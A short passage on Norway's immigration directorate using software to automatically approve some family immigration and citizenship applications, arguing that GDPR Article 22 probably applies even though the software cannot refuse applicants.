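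Norway's immigration directorate lets software approve some family immigration and citizenship applications, and caseworkers handle every application the software can't approve. The directorate relies completely on the software for the automated approvals. Although the software can't refuse anyone, Article 22 probably covers these approvals because it isn't limited to unfavourable decisions.
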